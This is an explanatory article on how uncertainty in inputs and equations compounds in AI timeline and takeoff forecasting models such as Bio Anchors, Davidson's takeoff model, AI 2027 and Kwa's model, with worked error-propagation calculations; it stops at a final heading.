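# How uncertainty compounds in multi-step models of AI timelines and takeoff

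## What AI timeline and takeoff models calculate

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. A takeoff model estimates how long AI will then take to get from that level to a much higher one. Policymakers and safety researchers use the results to judge how much time they have to prepare.

Forecasters estimate these dates by splitting the question into parts: how fast computing power grows, how fast algorithms improve, how much of each a given ability requires, and how much AI speeds up its own development. The forecaster supplies a number for each part, called an input (or often a "parameter"), and the model's equations combine the inputs to calculate a date. All of the inputs are uncertain, some by factors of thousands, and errors in them carry through to the date. Errors in growth rates are especially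 harmful because they compound over every year of the forecast. The best-known model of 2020 used a growth rate that was badly wrong, which is largely why its central date now looks about twenty years too late.

### Effective compute

A developer trains an AI system by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. The raw count understates progress, though, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore multiplies three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run:

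effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software efficiency is the number of base-year operations that one current operation is worth. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶ 2020 FLOP.

Because the three quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates:

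growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars

Adding growth rates works on a logarithmic scale but not with ordinary annual multiples. If one factor triples in a year and another doubles, their product grows sixfold, not fivefold. Forecasters therefore count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of one million. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective blog post, gives yearly figures from the research group Epoch AI. Physical compute in the largest runs grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve 3.0-fold, for a total of 10.7-fold after rounding. In OOMs, that is 0.56 plus 0.48, or about 1.03 a year.

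Of the three factors, software efficiency is the hardest to measure. It compares the training compute that old and new algorithms need to reach equal capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that this requires choosing a test of capability. The choice matters because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. The AI Futures Project also doubts that a single number for training compute still determines what an AI can do.

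### From a distance to a date

With progress in OOMs, the basic forecast is a division. The forecaster assumes a training requirement, meaning the effective compute that would be enough to train AI of the stated ability, and then works out:

years to arrival = OOMs still missing ÷ OOMs gained per year

In 1988, Hans Moravec compared computers with brains and predicted human-level AI in 2010, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The modern line of models starts with a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In the report, which forecasters call Bio Anchors, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

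Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes how Cotra estimated the unknown training requirement. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses at the computation that had "trained" it. The lowest is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments, and Cotra gave it 5% of the weight. The highest is the computation all nervous systems have performed over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and it got 10%. For three middle guesses, Cotra assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and varied how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. These guesses centre on 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP and share 65%. A guess based on the size of the human genome, about 10³³ FLOP, got 10%, and Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

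For the other side of the division, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025.

A simplified version of the calculation can be done by hand. The gap between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and the middle guess of 3 × 10³⁴ is 11.5 OOMs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, the three trends contribute 0.12, 0.12 and 0.15 OOMs a year, or 0.39 together. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 29 years, which gives 2049 counting from 2020. In Cotra's actual calculation, spending rose faster before 2025 and the trends levelled off later, and she used all the guesses, not just the middle one. Her result was similar, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded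 to 2050.

The weakest input was algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year. Later data cited by Astral Codex Ten put it at 200%. Correcting that input alone in the hand calculation raises the speed to 0.75 OOMs a year and brings the date forward to 2035. Using the measured growth of physical compute as well gives 2031. The guesses about brains and evolution drew much of the criticism at the time but mattered far less, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on algorithmic progress, and her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

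### The second distance

Takeoff models use the same division, with a new distance and a faster speed. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can readily handle 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 value, to when it can readily handle 100%. His best guess for the distance is 4 OOMs of effective compute. He estimates that without help from AI, developers would gain about 0.7 OOMs a year while they can still increase the share of the world's chips devoted to one training run, and about 0.4 a year after that. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, takeoff would last eight years.

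But AI speeds up progress while the gap is still closing, because once it performs half of the tasks in AI research, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a more careful treatment of investment first lengthens the eight years to about twelve, and automation then shortens them to about five. The size of the gap is also very uncertain. Davidson finds anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, which would take two to sixteen years at a steady 0.5 OOMs a year.

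*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies the same division to coding uplift instead of compute. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 for August 2026 and 20 for the point at which AI can replace the engineers. The model tracks uplift minus 1, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, it reaches 19 in May 2028.

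### Milestones

"Timeline" and "takeoff" mean little until the forecaster names the milestones. Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where human-level AI begins, while Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* starts the clock there. A three-year takeoff on one definition says nothing about the other. For timelines, the expert survey that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss put machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047 and the full automation of labour at 2116. The main milestones, besides Cotra's transformative AI, are these:

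- AGI (artificial general intelligence), in Davidson's sense: AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year.
- Automated Coder: AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman coder: a somewhat stronger version. Such an AI is as productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, work 30 times faster and exist in 30 copies each.
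- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI that can fully automate AI research, including the choice of experiments, and so makes human researchers obsolete.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence: AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

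### Reading a spread of dates

Uncertain inputs produce a spread of possible dates, which forecasters summarize with statistics such as the median, the date with half of the probability on either side. If five equally likely scenarios reach a milestone in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2035 and 2070, the median is 2030, but the average is 2038 because the one late scenario raises it. Forecasters can also calculate a median, but not an average, when AI never reaches the milestone in some scenarios.

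A percentile in a timeline forecast is the date by which the event has a given probability of having happened, so the median is the 50th percentile. In August 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for Automated Coder at June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, as Lifland and colleagues report. Lifland thus gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not have arrived by October 2070. The median alone doesn't show this range, or that the gap between the median and the 90th percentile is about sixteen times as long as the gap between the 10th percentile and the median.

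Standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. In the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of the probability falls within one standard deviation of the average. A normally distributed growth rate with an average of 0.5 OOMs a year and a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.6.

Many inputs are uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed amount. Forecasters often model these with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If the length of takeoff is lognormal with a median of four years and a standard deviation of a factor of two, about two-thirds of the probability lies between two and eight years, and the average is 5.1 years, above the median. A lognormal quantity is always positive, which suits durations and training requirements.

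### The published models

Later models differ from Bio Anchors mostly in how they set the training requirement and in how much detail they model AI's effect on research. The AI Futures Project's models, including those behind its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Thomas Kwa's model omits the time horizon and uses 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It appears in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The table marks a median as history where its authors or later data have superseded it.

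| Model | Published | What it chains | Inputs | Milestone | Median when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | Training requirement, algorithms, compute prices, spending | 4 main components | Transformative AI | 2050 (history) |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | June 2023 | The same, plus AI's effect on research and the economy | – | AGI | 2043, takeoff about 3 years (history) |
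| AI 2027 timelines model | April 2025 | Time horizon, AI's effect on research | – | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 (history) |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Time horizon, effective compute, automation of coding and of research judgement | 33 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) (history) |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | Compute, labour, software efficiency, share of tasks automated | 8 | Over 99% of AI research and development automated | 2032 |
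| Uplift model | August 2026 | Present uplift, its doubling time, uplift required | 3 | Automated Coder | May 2028 (history) |

The rows use different milestones, so their medians are not directly comparable. The medians also become outdated quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027.

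### Doubt about inputs and doubt about equations

A forecast can fail because an input is wrong or because the equations connect the inputs wrongly. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was a wrong input, and the rest of the model still works once it is replaced. Doubt about the equations, which forecasters call structural uncertainty, is harder to deal with. The AI 2027 timelines model assumed, without its builders noticing, that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, as though improvements never became harder to find. Wider ranges on the inputs would not have exposed this assumption, because it was in the equations.

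With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of this shift to new estimates for the inputs and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. It attributes the other three years to changes in the modelling. Two come from a weaker effect of early automation, which includes the repair just described, and one comes from counting the compute that experiments use.

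In autumn 2026 METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August model forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They have looked for the mistake in both the inputs and the equations but have not reached a firm conclusion about where it is.

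## Choosing the inputs and their ranges

For each input, the forecaster has to choose a range of values and decide how likely different values within it are. Sometimes the forecaster can start from measurements, and sometimes only from judgement. These choices greatly affect the forecast. In one comparison, changing only three inputs moved the same model's median date by 29 years.

### From evidence to a range

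The AI 2027 timelines model needed a doubling time for the time horizon. METR had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, based on few data points. It was unclear whether the faster pace would last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, reports that the forecasters chose a central value of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The interval contains both measurements, with some room on either side.

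In the METR note presenting his eight-input model, Thomas Kwa describes the input values as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around. One input is how much AI efficiency must improve for AI to go from automating 50% of AI research tasks to automating 73%. Kwa's range is from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, but David Rein would raise the lower end to about eightfold.

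A published confidence interval usually covers only the error in measuring a past trend. Forecasters need the rate for future years, so they also have to account for the chance that the trend will change.

### Shapes and their tails

The AI 2027 forecasters used lognormal distributions, and two percentiles are enough to determine each one. For the doubling time, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.5 and 9 months. The median is the square root of 2.5 × 9, or 4.7 months, close to the 4.5 they chose. The logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve, whose 10th and 90th percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is a factor of 1.65 in the doubling time. The distribution leaves a 10% chance of a doubling time below 2.5 months and a 10% chance of one above nine months.

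Kwa uses triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest allowed value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the highest. Davidson gave most inputs of the Full Takeoff Model a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform, meaning that equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equally likely.

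The table applies all three shapes to AI 2027's doubling time. In the lognormal, 2.5 and 9 months are the 10th and 90th percentiles. In the other two, they are hard limits, with 4.5 months as the peak or best guess.

| Shape | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance above 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.5 months | 4.7 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10% |
| Triangular | 3.6 months | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 0 |
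| Log-uniform pieces | 2.8 months | 4.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 0 |

The lognormal and the triangle have similar medians, but the lognormal has a longer upper tail. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main AI 2027 forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months. Reaching that from the starting horizon of 15 minutes takes about ten doublings, if a month has 167 working hours. At the 99th percentile, ten doublings at a steady pace take nearly 13 years with the lognormal and seven with the triangle. A forecaster who prefers a bounded shape can keep much of the longer tail by setting the limits well outside the 80% interval.

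The limits also affect how confident a result looks. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his own model, the median date reaches 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation requires efficiency to improve more than 37-fold. His range includes such values, but it ends at 67-fold, and his triangular distribution makes values near that limit rare. A distribution with a long tail would produce more late dates. Davidson acknowledges that his inputs never leave their ranges, but he thinks this partly offsets another of his choices, which made extreme outcomes too common.

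When a model adds up several lognormal delays, the median of the sum is larger than the sum of the medians, as titotal points out. For example, two independent delays with a median of one year each have a median total of more than two years. Running the model once with every input at its median can therefore give too early a date.

A hard limit makes sense where the evidence rules values out. Davidson redraws most of the inputs whenever they imply that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowers the median distance AI has to cover during takeoff from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and shortens the median takeoff from about five years to four.

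### How fast computing power is growing

A measured growth rate can go out of date quickly. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies bought Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Projecting the 2023 rate over the next three years would have given 216-fold growth, more than ten times the roughly 16-fold growth that a 2.5-fold annual rate gives.

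Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026.

Other measures of computing power give different rates:

- The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In 2024, Epoch AI had found rates from fourfold to ninefold, depending on which models and years it included.
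- The total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's own capacity grew faster, by about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, as another Epoch AI analysis estimates.
- Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports.
- Chip performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at 36% to 66%.

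A forecaster has to pick the measure that matches the model's equation, which is the fivefold rate for a model built on the largest training run. But if training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's chips grow only about threefold, the largest runs must use a growing share of the chips or last longer. Neither can continue for long, so the fivefold rate suits the next few years better than the 2030s. The fourfold-to-sixfold interval doesn't account for this limit, because it describes growth since 2020.

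### Why algorithmic progress is harder to measure

Researchers can estimate computing power from chip sales and specifications, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from comparisons of old and new methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects four estimates of the yearly gain, converted here to common units:

| What the researchers compared | Gain per year | Interval | OOMs per year |
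|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) | 0.43 |
| Training compute for image classification | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) | 0.40 |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) | 0.51 |
| Only those training gains that do not depend on the size of the run | 1.09× | none reported | 0.04 |

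The intervals are much wider than those for computing power. Suppose AI is 6 OOMs short of a training requirement and physical compute adds 0.7 OOMs a year. The gap closes in 5.3 years with the central estimate for language models, in 6.3 or 4.0 years with the ends of the interval, and in 8.1 years with the last row.

The last row is so low because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10% on a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. The measured gain then depends on the size of run researchers use for the comparison.

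*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency to the innovations it studied, of which a factor of 1,309 depends on scale and the remaining factor of about 2.6 does not. Most of the scale-dependent part comes from two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms happened because developers kept doing larger training runs.

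While training runs keep growing, developers also get the algorithmic gains that depend on size, so the higher rates describe their progress. The low rate of 0.04 OOMs a year becomes relevant if growth in compute stalls. A model that slows compute growth after 2030 but keeps algorithmic progress at its historical rate will therefore probably give dates that are too early.

Estimates based on benchmark scores also depend on assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the scores of many models, but it assumes that the rate doesn't depend on scale because it had too little data to test this. Its result also depends on how much it assumes compute contributes to a model's abilities. The smaller that contribution, the more of the observed improvement it must attribute to algorithms.

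AI companies are in a better position because they can compare old and new methods on their own large runs. Davidson guesses that they do so every few months. The size of the runs changes little in that time, so the distortion would be small. He asks the companies to publish the data.

Past rates may also understate current progress. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated a doubled pace at Anthropic, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. That estimate covers AI progress as a whole, so a forecaster can't simply double the algorithmic rate. Still, an interval based on data up to 2023 is probably too low for 2026.

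### Swapping inputs in the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) is a timeline model that replaces Cotra's comparisons with brains and evolution with a measured scaling law, which relates a language model's training compute to how well it predicts text. The better an AI predicts human text, the more of its writing a judge has to read to tell it from a person's. Epoch assumed that an AI can do science as well as a human if people cannot distinguish its scientific writing from a scientist's over a long enough passage. As Convergence Analysis, in *Now THIS is forecasting*, explains, the calculation has four steps:

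1. Choose how long the passage must be. Epoch suggested the length of a typical scientific paper.
2. Correct for imperfect judges. If an ideal judge would need 25 pages to identify the AI and people are ten times slower, people need 250.
3. Use the scaling law to find the training compute for an AI that passes. The forecaster enters 10th and 90th percentiles for the passage length and the correction, which yields a lognormal distribution for the training requirement. Epoch then updates it on the fact that no training run so far has produced transformative AI.
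4. Project algorithms, spending and hardware forward until they meet the requirement.

The training requirement is an upper bound, because AI might transform science without being able to imitate scientists.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the projections in step 4 matter. In 2022 the institute had run a four-month forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 89 experts, many from fields other than AI. Some of the questions resembled inputs of the Direct Approach. The researchers put the answers to those questions into the model and kept Epoch's values for everything else, including the training requirement.

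| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOMs per year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
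| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. At the middle of Epoch's ranges, the two together add about 0.63 OOMs a year. The superforecasters' ranges give 0.18, so the same increase takes much longer. The starting cost hardly mattered, because the difference between $35 million and $60 million is only 0.23 OOMs, which takes a few months at Epoch's rates.

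The comparison isn't exact. The tournament covered efficiency in image classification, not language models. Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch could also use research that came out after the tournament.

Spending has since grown faster than any of the three ranges allowed. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. These totals include much more than the largest training run. But if the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, spending on those runs must be growing about 3.4-fold a year, compared with a maximum of 1.9-fold in Epoch's range and 1.2-fold in the experts' range.

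Epoch did better on algorithms. Its range includes the three higher estimates in the earlier table, from 0.40 to 0.51 OOMs a year, which are about twice the top of the tournament ranges. Several forecasting teams knew that efficiency in image classification had doubled about every 16 months, or 0.23 OOMs a year. That rate is the very top of the experts' range, so the typical expert allowed for a slowdown but hardly at all for faster progress. Some forecasters argued that such rapid gains usually fade, and others that researchers had lost interest in efficiency. On spending, one team thought training costs were stuck at around $10 million.

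The tournament's answers also show that differences in inputs may explain only a little of a disagreement. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly, with transformative AI defined as world economic growth above 15% in a year. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65%, while the experts' direct answer was 16%. Part of the gap comes from the definition, but most forecasters evidently had doubts that could not be captured by changing these three inputs.

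### Lowering the training requirement

In the tournament comparison, the growth rates changed and the training requirement stayed the same. Davidson did the opposite with the Full Takeoff Model. For the training requirement he had used Cotra's distribution with small changes, which gave a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Since some people thought this too high, he ran the model again with a median of about 10³¹. These are the resulting dates for AI that can readily automate all cognitive tasks:

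| Percentile | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2030 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2055 |

Lowering the median requirement by a factor of 100,000 brought the median date forward by less than ten years, because effective compute grows exponentially. The 10th percentile moved by only about three years, but the 80th moved by 26 and the 90th by at least 45. Late dates come mostly from very high requirements, which the second distribution makes much rarer. The choice of distribution matters most for estimating how likely it is that AI will not arrive until late in the century. Median takeoff also became shorter, falling from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

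### Inputs without a range

A forecaster who gives an uncertain input a single value treats it as known exactly. This makes the spread of dates too narrow, and readers can't see the reason in the output.

The original AI 2027 timelines model started every simulation from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had clear error bars. Leaving out this uncertainty had a limited effect, because a true horizon half or twice as long would move the date by one doubling time, or about four and a half months.

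The model's other fixed input was a more serious problem. In simulations with faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling of the time horizon took exactly 10% less time than the one before, which also makes the horizon infinite at a finite date. titotal objected that the forecasters neither justified this figure nor gave it a range. Starting from 4.5 months, ten doublings take 36 months if each is 5% shorter than the last, 29 months at 10% and 20 months at 20%. The forecasters allowed for some doubt by giving about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, under which ten doublings take 45 months, but they left out reductions between zero and 10% and those above 10%. Lifland later gave the input a range.

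A range helps only if people can roughly agree on where it lies. According to Kwa, changing the corresponding input in the later AI Futures Model can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland and colleagues gave the strong disagreement about this input as one reason for developing their uplift method, which doesn't rely on time horizons.

Kwa's model also avoids time horizons, but it has its own fixed values. He sets the growth of software efficiency in January 2026 at fivefold a year, with no range, and uses a single path each for computing power and staff. Yet he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines. His simulations therefore show less uncertainty about the date than he himself describes.

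## Calculating the spread with formulas

Once every input has a range, the forecaster can calculate how wide a range of dates the inputs produce together. For a simple chain, this takes a few formulas and a pocket calculator. Scientists use the same formulas to find the error in a quantity they calculate from several measurements. JCGM, an international committee on measurement, gives these formulas and simulation as the two main methods in its reference work, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023).

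### Adding independent errors

Effective compute is the product of three factors, so their orders of magnitude (OOMs) can be added. A forecaster who overestimates software efficiency by a factor of two therefore gets a total that is 0.30 OOMs too high, whatever the values of the other two factors.

To combine the errors of several terms, statisticians use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. It measures the average squared error. Suppose a sum has two terms, with errors a and b. The squared error of the sum is:

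(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

If the errors are independent, knowing one gives no information about the other. The product ab is then sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages out to zero. That leaves:

variance of the sum = variance of one term + variance of the other

Standard deviations therefore combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so 3 and 4 give 5 rather than 7. If each of the three quantities multiplied to get effective compute has a standard deviation of 0.30 OOMs (a factor of two), their product has a standard deviation of √3 × 0.30 = 0.52 OOMs (a factor of 3.3). An error of a factor of eight would require all three to be off by a factor of two in the same direction.

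The same rule applies to subtraction, because squaring removes the minus sign. The distance to a milestone is the training requirement minus today's effective compute, both in OOMs. If the standard deviation is 1.4 OOMs for the requirement and 0.5 for today's compute, it is about 1.5 for the distance.

### The delta method and a worked example

The arrival time is a distance divided by a growth rate, T = D/g, and the rule for sums doesn't cover division. The delta method gets around this by replacing the curve with a straight line that touches it at the central estimate. Along that line, an error in an input changes the result by the error times the slope. The National Bureau of Standards' *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, which Harry Ku wrote in 1965, derives the method by expanding the function around the averages of its inputs, dropping every term that contains a squared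 error or a product of errors, and then calculating the variance of what is left. For independent inputs the result is:

variance of T ≈ (slope in D)² × variance of D + (slope in g)² × variance of g

For T = D/g, the slope in D is 1/g and the slope in g is −D/g². Dividing both sides by T² gives a form that is easier to remember, with SD for standard deviation:

(SD of T ÷ T)² ≈ (SD of D ÷ D)² + (SD of g ÷ g)²

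Consider an example with round numbers. AI is 6 OOMs short of the training requirement, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Hardware and spending together add 0.4 OOMs a year (standard deviation 0.1), and software adds 0.5 (standard deviation 0.2). All three inputs are normally distributed and independent. Total growth of 0.9 OOMs a year is a little below the 1.03 in Epoch AI's figures. The calculation has four steps:

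1. Add the growth rates and their variances. The total is 0.9 OOMs a year, with a variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and so a standard deviation of 0.224.
2. Divide the distance by the growth rate: 6 ÷ 0.9 = 6.7 years.
3. Combine the relative errors. They are 1.5 ÷ 6 = 25% for the distance and 0.224 ÷ 0.9 = 24.8% for growth, which together give 35.2%.
4. Take 35.2% of 6.7 years. The standard deviation of the arrival time is about 2.35 years.

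If the arrival time were normally distributed, its 10th and 90th percentiles would lie 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre, at 3.7 and 9.7 years.

A forecaster who entered the growth rate as a single number would get a standard deviation of only 1.67 years. In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) found several published psychology studies that had made this mistake by treating the denominator as exact. In Franz's simulations, the resulting intervals miss the true value too often whenever the denominator has a larger relative error than the numerator.

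### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

If today's effective compute is 0.3 OOMs lower than the forecaster thinks, the projection is 0.3 OOMs too high in every future year. If effective compute grows by 0.9 OOMs a year, correcting the error delays every milestone by four months.

An error in the estimated growth rate accumulates each year. If true growth is 0.224 OOMs a year below the estimate, effective compute will be 0.224 OOMs below the forecast after one year and 2.2 OOMs below it after ten.

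Growth also fluctuates from one year to the next around its long-run rate. If these yearly errors are independent, good and bad years partly offset each other. With a standard deviation of 0.224, ten of them have a total variance of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of just 0.7 OOMs. In general, a persistent error grows in proportion to time and independent yearly errors grow with its square root:

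| Years ahead | Starting level off by 0.3 OOMs | Independent yearly errors of 0.224 | Persistent growth error of 0.224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Many errors fall in between, for example when a chip shortage lasts three years. The National Bureau of Standards gives a formula for averages of errors that are correlated, meaning that they tend to go in the same direction. Applied to a total over n years, it becomes:

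variance of the total = n × variance of one year × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

A correlation of 0 gives the independent case and a correlation of 1 gives the persistent one. If every pair of years has a correlation of 0.3, the ten-year spread is about 1.4 OOMs, nearly twice the spread for independent years.

The history of other technologies offers a test of these rules. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a technology doesn't make up for a bad year later. The forecaster estimates the constant rate by averaging the last m yearly changes. Such an average has a variance of 1/m times that of a single change, and the error in it then repeats in every year of the forecast. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly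 shocks, the forecast for t years ahead has this variance:

K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from new shocks, and the t²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The two are equal when t = m, so error in the growth rate contributes more than new shocks once a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it. A forecast that extrapolates METR's fast trend of 2024 and 2025 reaches that point within about two years.

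For example, the cost of transistors fell by about 0.22 OOMs a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.10. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.57 OOMs (a factor of 3.7) if the forecaster has the last five yearly changes. With all 37 changes in the data, it is 0.37 OOMs (a factor of 2.4).

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies. Using only the data a forecaster would have had at the time, they estimated each growth rate from five yearly changes, predicted up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with time much as the theory predicts, once the researchers allowed for good years tending to follow good years. But they had excluded 13 other technologies because the records showed no statistically significant improvement. The test therefore includes few cases where progress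 stopped for good, which is one of the main risks in a forecast about AI.

They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger yearly shocks, so rapid growth in effective compute is no reason to expect steady growth. Over a few years, though, the persistent error matters more than the yearly shocks. Adding independent yearly errors of 0.224 OOMs to the worked example raises the standard deviation of the arrival time only from 2.35 to about 2.4 years.

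### Why the late tail is longer

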